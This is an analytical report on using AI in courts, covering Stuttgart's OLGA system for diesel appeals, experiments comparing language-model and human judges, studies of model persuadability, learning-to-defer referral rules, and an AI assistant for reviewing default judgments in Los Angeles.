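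The next task is to list the reasons in the airline's explanation. A long defence may mention a sick pilot on page 3 and a thunderstorm on page 15. The system can list each reason with its page number, and the judge can check each entry quickly. A missing entry is harder to spot, so the judge should still read the defence, or the airline should be able to see the list and correct it.

Grouping all claims from the same flight is also safe, and it helps the court treat the passengers alike. Grouping by cause is riskier. If a storm on Monday left the aircraft in the wrong city on Tuesday, the delay could be labelled "weather" or "poor planning", and the label largely determines who wins.

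Circumstances are extraordinary if the event was outside the normal activity of an airline and beyond its actual control. The Court of Justice has ruled that a collision with a bird qualifies and that a technical fault generally does not. If the passenger accepts that a bird hit the plane, the system can usefully point the judge to the bird ruling. The parties may then argue over whether the airline should have had a spare aircraft nearby. The judge can't check a proposed answer to that question without weighing all the evidence. A mistake would probably stand, because a €400 claim is normally too small for an appeal in Germany. The judge should therefore handle this part of the case from the start.

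German courts near large airports receive many such claims. According to Spoenle (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, two projects, FRAUKE and MAKI, aim to help these courts. Both resemble OLGA, a system that the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart had already built for another kind of mass claim.

### OLGA and the diesel appeals

Car buyers across Germany sued Volkswagen, Mercedes, Porsche and other carmakers over software that allegedly cut a diesel engine's emissions only during official tests. Almost every first-instance ruling in the Stuttgart region led to an appeal. In 2023 the Higher Regional Court there had more than 13,000 diesel appeals pending, and hundreds more arrived each month. The files were repetitive because the law firms used templates, but a single appeal document could run to more than 180 pages, with the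 important details in a different place each time.

The court launched OLGA (a German acronym for "Higher Regional Court Assistant") in 2022 with the state justice ministry and IBM. Development took about six months. Judges from the specialised diesel panels worked out the requirements with IBM's designers.

For each appeal, OLGA analyses the first-instance judgment, the grounds of appeal and the response, and extracts details such as the vehicle and engine type, the emissions standard, whether the maker recalled the car, the purchase price and date, and the mileage at purchase and at the last hearing. The judges decide in advance which details it looks for. They also define the categories of case, based on their previous rulings, and specify which combination of details puts an appeal in each category. Spoenle considers a detail especially reliable when it comes from the part of the judgment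 that lists undisputed facts, which fits the criterion about disputes.

Judges can filter their cases by any of these details. For instance, a presiding judge can schedule one day of hearings for cases with the same engine, emissions standard and law firm. OLGA also shows where in the file it found each detail. In quite a few appeals it finds several values or contradictory ones, as might happen if the judgment gave one emissions standard and the appeal, copied from a template, gave another. It then leaves the case unassigned and shows the judge what it found, and the judge decides how to classify the case.

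OLGA also helps write the decision when a panel wants to reject an appeal without a hearing, under section 522(2) of the code of civil procedure. The panel writes a standard decision for a category of case, and OLGA inserts the price, dates, mileage and other details, which judges previously had to find and copy by hand.

A change in the law soon disrupted this. While a diesel case from another German court was pending at the Court of Justice, the advocate general, an adviser to that court, raised legal issues that made it harder for the Stuttgart panels to reject appeals in this way. On 21 March 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's emissions rules protect individual buyers as well as the public. Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed on 26 June, holding that buyers could keep the car and claim compensation of between 5% and 15% of the purchase price, even if the maker had not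 acted intentionally.

OLGA now needed information that many files did not contain. A buyer who has used a car for years may have no loss left to claim if the car still sells well. The buyer receives the smaller of *D* and *P* − *U* − *R*, or nothing if *P* − *U* − *R* is zero or less, where *D* is the panel's figure for the original loss, *P* the purchase price, *U* the value of the use so far and *R* the resale value. German courts usually calculate *U* by multiplying the price by the share of the car's expected mileage that the buyer has driven. For example, a buyer might pay €30,000 for a new car, drive it 150,000 of an expected 250,000 kilometres, and have a car now worth €13,000. The use is worth €18,000, which brings the total with the resale value to €31,000. That is more than the purchase price, so the buyer gets nothing.

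The panels agreed on a standard order asking the parties for the missing data, such as the current mileage and the date of first registration. In 2024 each panel tested the order on at most 100 older appeals, and the court then gradually extended the procedure to all the others. The project team worked on connecting OLGA to a commercial database of resale values, so that it could do the calculation and refer cases with no remaining loss to the judges. If some loss remained, the court could send the parties an estimate and invite them to settle.

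### What reduced the backlog

By autumn 2025, fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 diesel appeals ever filed in Stuttgart were still pending. Spoenle credits OLGA with helping the panels reduce the backlog quickly. But the 28,000 includes appeals that the court closed before OLGA existed, so the backlog was always smaller than that. The fall from 13,000 pending appeals in 2023 is still impressive, especially as new ones kept arriving.

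Several other things happened at the same time. Four panels specialised in diesel cases. The rulings of 2023 settled questions that had made judges hesitate, and the invitations to settle may have ended some disputes. First-instance diesel cases fell rapidly in 2025, which would have reduced the number of new appeals. The data order could also have worked without AI, because a buyer's lawyer who looks up the mileage and resale value can see that the claim is worthless and withdraw it. Delay may have helped too, because a buyer who keeps driving while waiting adds to *U*, and the claim shrinks if the car loses value more slowly than the court's formula assumes. Spoenle gives no figures for a similar court without OLGA, so the system's contribution is unknown. It very probably saved copying time, but it may have contributed little to closing most of the cases.

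### Sorting can decide a case

OLGA's extraction of a purchase price easily meets all four criteria, but its category for buyers with no remaining loss does not. In the example above, the buyer gets nothing because the court expects the car to last 250,000 kilometres. If the court expected 300,000, the use would be worth only €15,000 and the buyer would have a remaining loss of €2,000. Reasonable judges can differ in their estimates of the car's lifespan. Once a panel has written its estimate into the system, the system uses it to sort every similar case.

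A claim that OLGA puts in the no-loss category can be rejected without a hearing. German law provides some protection, since the judges must be unanimous, warn the appellant and consider any reply. But at the time, an appellant could challenge such a rejection only if more than €20,000 was at stake, far more than the loss on an ordinary car. If OLGA wrongly puts a good claim in this category, the judge receives a rejection template with the details already filled in, whereas a worthless claim wrongly listed for a hearing only wastes a morning of the court's time. A court with limited time for checking should therefore spend most of it on the no-loss category.

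Sorting can also help claimants. Once the worthless claims were out of the way, the Stuttgart panels had more time for hearings with the other buyers. Without sorting, everyone would have had to wait.

The European Court of Human Rights faces the same choice on a larger scale. It had more than 60,000 cases pending at the end of 2024, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German site for legal scholarship. Fikfak (2021), in *What Future for Human Rights?*, reported that the court's president at the time, Robert Spano, was looking into algorithms to help with new applications. In *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer support digitising documents, applying fixed rules when registering applications, and grouping similar complaints against the same state. They reject using AI to predict whether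 a state has violated the convention.

Their list largely fits the four criteria, but applying a fixed rule can still require judgment. An applicant has four months to apply after the final decision in the national courts. A program can count four months perfectly, but it can be hard to tell which decision was final, because a hopeless appeal in those courts doesn't extend the deadline. The system should therefore count only from a date that a lawyer has confirmed.

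Grouping similar complaints has a different weakness, which is that an application with a new argument may look much like two hundred old ones. Fikfak and Helfer warn that algorithms trained on past rulings tend to reproduce them, whereas the Strasbourg court reads the convention as a living instrument and extends its protection over time. Strasbourg is also a court of last resort whose decisions are nearly always final, so a sorting mistake is harder to undo there than in most national courts. The court could reduce the risk by letting the system group applications for joint handling and having a lawyer read each one for anything new before it is rejected.

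### What language models do with contested law

The criterion about disputes would be too cautious if language models handled contested questions better than judges. Eric Posner, a law professor in Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested this by giving models the same cases that researchers earlier gave to American federal judges.

In the first experiment, 31 judges heard a simulated war-crimes appeal. The defendant was an officer who had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether guilt required that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. The researchers varied whether the precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether they described the defendant as remorseful or as mocking the tribunal. The precedent had no statistically significant effect on the judges, but the description of the defendant did.

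In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each of the four versions 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent made a significant difference to the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 40% of the judges. Its results resembled those of 91 law students who had taken the same test. In twelve of fourteen reruns, mostly with newer models, the results were also closer to the students' than to the judges'. But when the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions, perhaps because appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

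The successor study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case and a stronger model. A passenger suffered $750,000 in pain and disfigurement damages in a car crash, and the judge had to choose between Nebraska law, which would give her the full amount, and Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000. In half of the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the place of the accident. In the others, it sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the 61 human judges had done so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%.

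The judges' departures from the law followed a pattern. Only 31% applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. Avoiding the cap for that reason is a plain failure to apply the law under a firm rule, where GPT-5 did better, but it may be a legitimate use of discretion under a standard. Posner and Saran are unsure that South Dakota's law required the answer they counted as correct, which GPT-5 gave in every South Dakota run. If all of a state's courts relied on one such model, its reading of a flexible standard would in practice become a fixed rule that no court had adopted.

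In their earlier study, Posner and Saran conclude that AI should decide cases only where it can apply a rule mechanically and society agrees that it should. They argue that GPT-4o can't be a better judge than the professionals, because law students would then be better judges too. This argument is weak because students may well follow precedent more faithfully than judges while being worse at managing a trial or assessing a witness. A better reason for caution is that both experiments gave the model tidy written arguments for each side, whereas in a real dispute one side often argues much better than the other.

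*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much an AI judge's decision depends on which advocate argues the case. The study used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote short arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups, some using the same models as the advocates, then acted as judges and chose a winner. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so their identity should have made no difference to a judge that considered only the merits. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ times respectively, persuadability is measured as |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. It is 0 when they win equally often and 0.5 when one of them always wins.

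Every AI judge could be swayed to some degree by the stronger advocate, who won on average between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. With the large commercial models as judges, the stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% of the time on average, and 66% to 79% when the advocates were most unequal. If a court let such a model recommend whether a delay was extraordinary, an airline with a specialist law firm would have a similar advantage over a passenger who writes her own claim.

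Judges should be open to some persuasion, because a hearing requires it. The advocates did better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal content had some effect on the decisions. But Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so nobody knows whether the models are more easily swayed than the people they would assist. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, which makes it hard to say which advocate deserved to win.

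The order of the arguments should not affect the result, but swapping it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% for the large commercial models. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. The 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is about what one would expect from running the same case twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time when it saw no arguments, but changed its result in 16% to 18% of trials when the order changed.

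Arguing with a model can also mislead a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 55% to 66% of trials when an opposing argument came as a reply to its own answer, but in only 11% to 18% when it received the same argument without seeing its earlier view. A judge who pushes back against such a model therefore learns very little if it then agrees. GPT-5.1 did not share this weakness, so a court would have to test the model it planned to use. Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Disputed questions of law are a poor choice of task until a court has shown that its own model is steadier.

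### What British judges would hand over

The twelve judges in the 2025 focus groups mostly agreed on which tasks to give to AI, and their choices fit the four criteria. The group included five justices of the UK Supreme Court but only one judge from the county court, where most ordinary civil trials take place. Solovey and colleagues report that the judges were open to AI for extensions of time, bulk administration, summaries of large files and child-friendly versions of judgments. Some would let it set out the background facts in an appeal, where a lower court has already found them. They would not let it find the facts at a trial, because that may depend on who is telling the truth.

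Other suggestions fit less well. Some judges could imagine AI resolving many small claims entirely, such as a £500 dispute over a second-hand car. One pointed out that people in England and Wales bring about 1.5 million small money claims a year, most of which never reach a judge. But even a £500 dispute can depend on whether the seller lied, and a system that settled it alone would be full automation, which the senior judges of England and Wales have since ruled out. The groups also saw a role for AI in recommending sentences. One judge thought human involvement in sentencing minor offences did more harm than good, because it allowed personal preferences to affect the sentence. A recommended sentence can't be checked against a correct answer, so the only argument for using AI here is consistency, which is a real benefit but doesn't stop a system from being too harsh in every case.

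For the most serious decisions, some judges cared less about accuracy than about who decides. One could imagine society insisting that a human decide whether to take a child from its family, even if AI would do it better. The groups also recognised that attitudes might change after 15 years of AI making other decisions. The four criteria don't cover this concern, so a court that wants to respect it has to exclude such cases by type.

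The judges also raised drawbacks that apply even to tasks that pass every test. Judges browsing through a file sometimes come across a document that doesn't fit, which they would miss if they read only the system's extracts. Junior judges who rely on model answers may not develop the skill to criticise them. A court could limit both problems by having each judge work through some files without the system, including routine ones.

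## Deciding who looks at the case first

Two courts can give the same task to the same system and get different results, because one judge reads the file before seeing the system's output and the other reads it afterwards. A court can have the judge decide and the system write the reasons, or have the system recommend an outcome for the judge to review. It can also have the judge and the system decide separately, then compare their answers. In other arrangements, the system only flags possible errors in the judge's draft, or it decides routine cases itself and refers the rest to a judge.

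### The judge decides and the system writes the reasons

Judges in the Chinese city of Shenzhen handled 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 (Zheng, 2026). They use a court-built language model to write judgments. According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024), the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that text into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last however much the technology improves, because judges will still have to answer for the result.

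When the judge decides first and the AI then drafts the ruling, the court saves writing time, which is a large share of the work on a simple claim. In principle the judge stays independent, because the judge chooses an outcome before any machine has suggested one. The arrangement also does well under the delegation test. The Colombian ruling stood because the judge had reached a decision before opening ChatGPT.

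The danger is that the model will write reasons to fit the conclusion. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes find that they can't justify the result, and change it. A model told to support a conclusion will nearly always produce something that reads well. The models in Suttle and Lillis's study wrote arguments for both sides of every appeal. If the judge in the builder's case wrongly decides that the homeowner complained too late, the model will fluently explain why lateness defeats the complaint, making a hunch look like legal reasoning. Liu and Li argue from behavioural research that this may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so the worry is plausible but unproven. A simple precaution is to have the model also write the best reasons for the opposite result. If they are just as convincing,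 the case is closer than the judge thought.

In practice, the judge may not go first. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) says the Shenzhen system also works during trials, analysing the facts and key issues, generating reasoning and retrieving precedents. A judge who has had such an analysis on screen throughout the hearing has not formed a view alone. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes a worse problem in China's "smart courts", where judges start from the outcome an algorithm recommends and then search for precedents to justify it.

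### The system recommends and the judge reviews

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that handles disputes outside the courts, offers an AI arbitrator for construction cases. According to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the association trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

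The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the order of work. Each party submits a position statement, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes. The system then produces a timeline and summaries of the case and its key issues, and the parties can comment on them. The human arbitrator edits the system's account of the key issues, reads its analysis of each one and can give the system feedback. Finally, the system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues. The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft award.

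Having the parties check the summaries is a good idea, because a builder whose claim for extra tiles has been left out will notice at once and has every reason to complain. But this check covers only what the parties said. The analysis and the draft award are more likely to influence the arbitrator, and the parties can't object if the analysis ignored their best argument. A court probably won't help them later, because American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, according to David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The association makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching the system's errors, and few people can catch them after that.

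The promised savings are uncertain. In October 2025, before the launch, the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reported that cases in early testing finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The association later told Bloomberg Government that case time could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%. But according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI arbitrator had issued no award by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to using it.

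### How a draft anchors its reader

Reviewing a recommendation exposes the judge to anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or idea to pull later judgments towards it. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, seeing a wheel stop at a random number influenced people's estimates of unrelated quantities. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that a machine's first draft is a far stronger anchor than a random number because it is plausible and well organised. On this account, a lawyer who starts from such a draft has already accepted its framing and its theory of the case, and only edits from there. Martin is extending general psychology to lawyers, but more direct evidence supports the same conclusion.

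In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary and a set of user reviews, in one order or the other. The summary pulled their ratings towards it more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People choosing a product have less at stake than judges and no duty to be impartial, but the result suggests that judges should read the evidence before the AI summary.

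Professionals who form their own view first can still be swayed by an AI system. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own assessments before seeing an AI system's advice. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own answer and 1 means adopting the system's, they averaged 0.51. Moving halfway is sensible if the two answers are equally good. It is a problem if people move just as far towards bad advice, and *Who Should Predict?* (2023) cites earlier research in which people relied too much on an AI second opinion when it was wrong. A judge can choose a figure for damages between two others, but can't move halfway on whether a builder broke a contract.

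However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk scores. A score is easy to reject, but rejecting a draft judgment means writing another one. Judges are therefore most tempted to accept a draft when they are busiest, which is also when courts most want the help.

A draft can also carry influences that its reader cannot see. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse warn in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (2026) that an AI clerk might introduce ideological bias or be open to manipulation by the parties, and that the human judge "can only do so much" about it. The advantage that Suttle and Lillis found for the stronger advocate would also reach the judge hidden in the neutral prose of a recommendation. This is a practical concern in England and Wales, where the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, announced AI legal assistants for Crown Court judges in 2026, according to Legal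 Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*.

Martin suggests asking for three ways to frame the problem before asking for a draft, each with its strongest argument and its most serious weakness. A judge could ask for the issues and each side's best answer to them, with no suggested outcome. A court could enforce this sequence with software that keeps the draft locked until the judge has entered a provisional result and a sentence or two of reasons. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that screen design affects how judges use a model's output.

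That entry would also serve as the record that Quebec's checklist for judges recommends. It would help people detect excessive reliance on AI in an award that cites no invented cases, a problem that Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raised after the Quebec annulment. But a judge in a hurry can type just "claim allowed" to open the lock, and an entry that short would prove very little.

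### Judge and system decide separately

The judge and the AI system can also decide from the same materials without seeing each other's answers, and someone can then review the cases where they disagree. The closest thing to a test of this is Posner and Saran's work, in which models and judges decided the same cases. As their car-crash case showed, a judge who disagrees with the model may have made a mistake or used legitimate discretion. A disagreement is therefore a reason to review the case, but it doesn't establish who was right.

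Having the judge decide before seeing the AI system's output saves the judge no time. The judge still does all the usual work, and someone then has to study any differences between the decision and the output. But the judge's first decision is free of the system's influence, and the court learns how often the two differ. That may be worth the extra work in decisions such as detention, where a mistake does immediate harm.

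Having the judge and the system decide separately fails when both make the same mistake, because their agreement then looks like confirmation. A model trained on past rulings may well share the habits of the judges who wrote them. When the two decisions differ, a judge who reviews the differences personally may drift towards the system's answer, as the pathologists did, and bringing in a second judge doubles the cost. If court managers start counting each judge's disagreements, judges will learn to guess the system's answer, and their decisions will no longer be independent of it.

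### The system only flags possible errors

At the US Social Security Administration (SSA), administrative law judges hear disability claimants and decide whether they qualify for benefits. Staff in the agency's appeals office developed a program called Insight, which flags about 30 kinds of potential error in those decisions. Analysts in that office use it when recommending whether to affirm, modify, reverse or send back a decision (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019). Judges and their writers can also use it to improve their drafts.

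A checker saves the judge little or no time on the case itself, but it saves time later if fewer decisions go wrong and return on appeal. It interferes with the judge's independence less than any other arrangement, provided that it runs after the judge has found the facts, chosen the result and written the reasons, and that it suggests no answers.

The main limit of an AI system that checks a judge's draft is that it can find only errors that show in the material it reads. It might flag a draft in which the judge finds that the roof leaked but awards the builder the full price without explanation, but it can't detect that the judge believed the wrong witness. A report that finds no errors may therefore reassure a judge who ought to reconsider. If there are too many false alarms, judges stop reading them. Writers may also learn which phrases avoid warnings, and the decisions then improve only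 in form.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

Estonia is the country most often linked with letting an AI system decide routine cases and refer the rest, because of a story that its government denies. In March 2019 Wired reported that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story and added that a human judge could revise the machine's decisions.

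Three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice was still receiving questions about the Wired article. The ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and said there had been no such project "or even an ambition". The ministry planned instead to automate the payment-order procedure, a simple process with a few fixed steps. A single department in one courthouse handles these orders, which make up about half of Estonia's civil cases. Court officials carry out the procedure, and software already tracks the deadlines and generates and sends the documents. The ministry's two machine-learning projects at the time were for transcribing hearings and removing names from published decisions. It did not rule out using AI to assist judges later.

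The real plan is more useful to other courts than the legend. It is meant for a large group of cases that follow a fixed procedure, and it doesn't require a machine that can weigh evidence. Germany's payment orders follow such a procedure, and a case can go to a judge if the debtor objects. This is a referral rule, which determines which cases the system handles and which go to a judge first. It requires no prediction because a party triggers it, but a debtor's silence is as weak a sign of agreement here as it is before a default judgment.

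Letting the system decide routine cases and pass the rest to the judge saves more of the judge's time than any other order, since the judge never opens most of the files. Judges still form their own view of the cases they receive. The typical failure is that a hard case looks routine, so no judge reads it and nobody discovers the mistake unless a party complains.

### Referral rules

When a court can't rely on a party's objection to determine which cases go to a judge, it needs another rule. Research on "learning to defer" explains why the rule should consider how well a judge would decide the case, as well as how unsure the system is. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues studied a model that either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, which leaves the decision to a person. Older methods improved only the model's own answers, but they trained this model to improve the combined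 results of model and person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag split the task between a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a "rejector", which chooses who should decide. They note that the expert may have information the model lacks. In court, this could be a witness's answer.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives a formula for the cost of such an arrangement. With errors simply counted, it becomes:

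L = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ)mᵢ + sᵢ(hᵢ + γ)]

Here sᵢ is 1 if case *i* goes to the judge and 0 if the system keeps it. The value of mᵢ is 1 if the system would get the case wrong and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the same for the judge. The constant γ is the penalty for a referral, as a fraction of the penalty for an error. Nobody knows mᵢ and hᵢ in advance, so the court must estimate them from similar past cases. It should refer a case when the system's chance of error exceeds the judge's by more than γ.

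A confidence rule sends the judge the cases in which the system has low confidence, even if the judge is more likely than the system to get them wrong. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes a better alternative, a score for each case that estimates whether the human is more likely than the model to be right.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a court has 1,000 claims, 700 easy and 300 hard. The judge would get 5 of the easy claims and 45 of the hard ones wrong, while the AI system would get 7 of the easy claims and 36 of the hard ones wrong.

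| Who decides | Errors in 700 easy claims | Errors in 300 hard claims | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decides everything | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| System decides everything | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| System takes easy claims, judge takes hard ones | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Judge takes easy claims, system takes hard ones | 5 | 36 | 41 |

The natural division, in which the system takes the easy claims and the judge takes the hard ones, is the worst of the four and produces more errors than either would make alone. The system is wrong in 12% of the hard claims and only 1% of the easy ones, so if it were well calibrated, it would be less confident about the hard claims and a confidence rule would refer them to the judge. But the judge is wrong in 15% of them. Each kind of claim should go to whoever makes fewer errors on it, which here means giving the hard claims to the system and the easy ones to the judge.

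"Easy" and "hard" may also be the wrong categories. Suppose 100 of the hard claims depend on live witnesses, and the judge errs in 10 of them and the system in 20. The other 200 depend on documents, and the judge errs in 35 of them and the system in 16. The totals for hard claims are still 45 errors for the judge and 36 for the system. If the court sends the judge only the witness cases and leaves everything else to the system, there are 7 errors in the easy claims, 10 in the witness cases and 16 in the document cases. That makes 33, fewer than any arrangement in the table, and the judge hears 100 cases.

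The calculation must count the judge's time separately. If an easy claim takes ten minutes, sending all 700 to the judge takes about 117 hours and prevents two errors, or about 58 hours per error. A court with a long queue might reasonably refuse to do this. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) criticises earlier research for neglecting such limits on human capacity. In the formula, a longer queue means a higher γ, so the system should decide more of the borderline cases itself.

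Where the law requires a judge to decide every contested claim, the system can't take the hard ones, even if it would make fewer errors. The court can still change the order of work, for example by having the judge and the system decide the 300 hard claims separately and then reviewing those on which they disagree. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 5 claims (300 × 15% × 12%). With two possible outcomes per claim, they would disagree on about 70, and carefully reviewing those could catch most of the judge's 45 errors. If instead all the system's errors were on claims that the judge also got wrong, they would disagree on only 9, and 36 errors would go unnoticed. A court therefore needs to know how much the errors overlap as well as how many there are.

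Error rates also change over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) point out that most of this research assumes a human expert of fixed reliability, although people's reliability varies with fatigue and cognitive biases. Their method adjusts referrals to the expert's recent record, and it beat earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. Those tasks have correct answers that can be used to score the expert, but a court may wait a year for an appeal to reveal a mistake, and most judgments are never appealed. Moving cases away from a judge after a bad week would also conflict with the principle that the law assigns the judge in advance, which the Colombian and Argentine courts relied on. Courts can more easily re-estimate the error rates for each type of case at fixed intervals and apply the same referral rule to every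 judge until the next review.

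## Making the system's output quick to check

In nearly all of these arrangements, someone has to check the system's output. Suppose a question takes *t* minutes to answer from the file and *v* minutes to check, and the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases. A reader who redoes the wrong answers spends *v* + *pt* minutes on average, which is faster than working alone only if *v* is less than (1 − *p*)*t*. If a question takes ten minutes to answer and the system is wrong one time in five, a four-minute check brings the average down to six minutes, while an eight-minute check saves nothing. The formula assumes that the reader catches every wrong answer, but how many the reader catches depends heavily on what the system shows with each answer.

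### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their main example, if an AI system reports only that a maze has a way out, people must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can't show that a maze has no way out, because a route that hits a wall doesn't rule out other routes. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, the reader needs routes to all three.

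A judge can confirm in seconds that a homeowner first complained of a leak on 3 March if the AI system cites the email on page 41 of the court file. If the system reports that the homeowner never complained, there is no page to cite, and the judge has to read the whole file. Risk scores are harder still to check. A tool can list the factors that raised a defendant's score, such as age and earlier arrests, but nobody can tell from the list whether this defendant will reoffend.

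Fok and Weld collected 29 experimental results on people who made decisions with an AI system's advice and explanations. In five, people could use the explanation to check the system's recommendation, and in all five the people and the system together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't allow such a check, and it produced no such gain beyond what the recommendation and a confidence score achieved alone. This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. In two of the experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and were given an AI system's reasoning, but Fok and Weld counted the reasoning as checkable only in the experiment where it was interactive.

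### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling made for the claimant because the defendant never answered the claim. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, are sent as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases every year. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases there, so there is usually nobody to point out a defect in a request. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per request to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

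In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues to collect them. The files averaged about 55 pages. Law student research assistants checked each case three times, using guidelines the team had developed with the court's judges and attorneys, and the majority answer counted as correct. By this standard, the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright, for instance because the claim was too old. It should have reduced the amount in 10% and required corrected papers in 32%. An earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, covered 100 granted judgments and found 37 that needed amendment, four that needed reduction and four that the court should have refused.

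The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. A wrongly granted judgment also doesn't mean that the defendant owed nothing, since the debt may have been real even though the debt buyer failed to prove it. But the court seems to catch very few of these defects. It refused none of 92 randomly chosen requests, although six had defects serious enough for refusal.

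### How the Default Assistant cites its evidence

The same team built the Default Assistant to help with this review. It turns the scanned files into text, keeping the layout of tables, and stores them page by page so that no table or heading gets split. It then works through the legal requirements, each broken into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the defendant's last payment and whether a sworn declaration supports that date. For each question, the assistant retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to contain the answer.

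A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the question. An ordinary program then searches the original file for each one, replaces the model's version with an exact copy and discards anything it can't find. The model writes its answer only after this check. It answers "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining quotes. The user sees the quotes below the explanation and can open the original page with the passage highlighted. If the answer to any of the smaller questions is "not satisfied", the whole requirement fails.

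The order of these steps matters because a model that answers first and looks for support afterwards can choose quotes to fit its answer, whereas this one has to start from passages that exist. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which starting from passages led to fewer unsupported statements. As with other retrieval systems, the model may still misread a quote or the search may miss a page, although the search rarely missed pages in the 20 cases used for development. The assistant also shares the maze route's weakness, because a quote can confirm that a date is in the file but not that it is missing.

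### Results by requirement

To test the assistant, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a session designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They randomly split the students into groups in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases using the same checklist, with at most ten minutes per case. Only some students saw the assistant's recommendations. The comparison uses 204 evaluations made with the assistant and 204 made without it.

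Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also took 25.9% less time. The earlier draft, which had 217 evaluations per group, reported a gain of 4.9 points and the same time saving.

| Requirement | Accuracy: students alone | Accuracy: assistant alone | Accuracy: students with assistant | Time saved | Defects caught without and with assistant |
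|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and within four years | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
| Balance proven as of the lender's write-off | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's last known address proven | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
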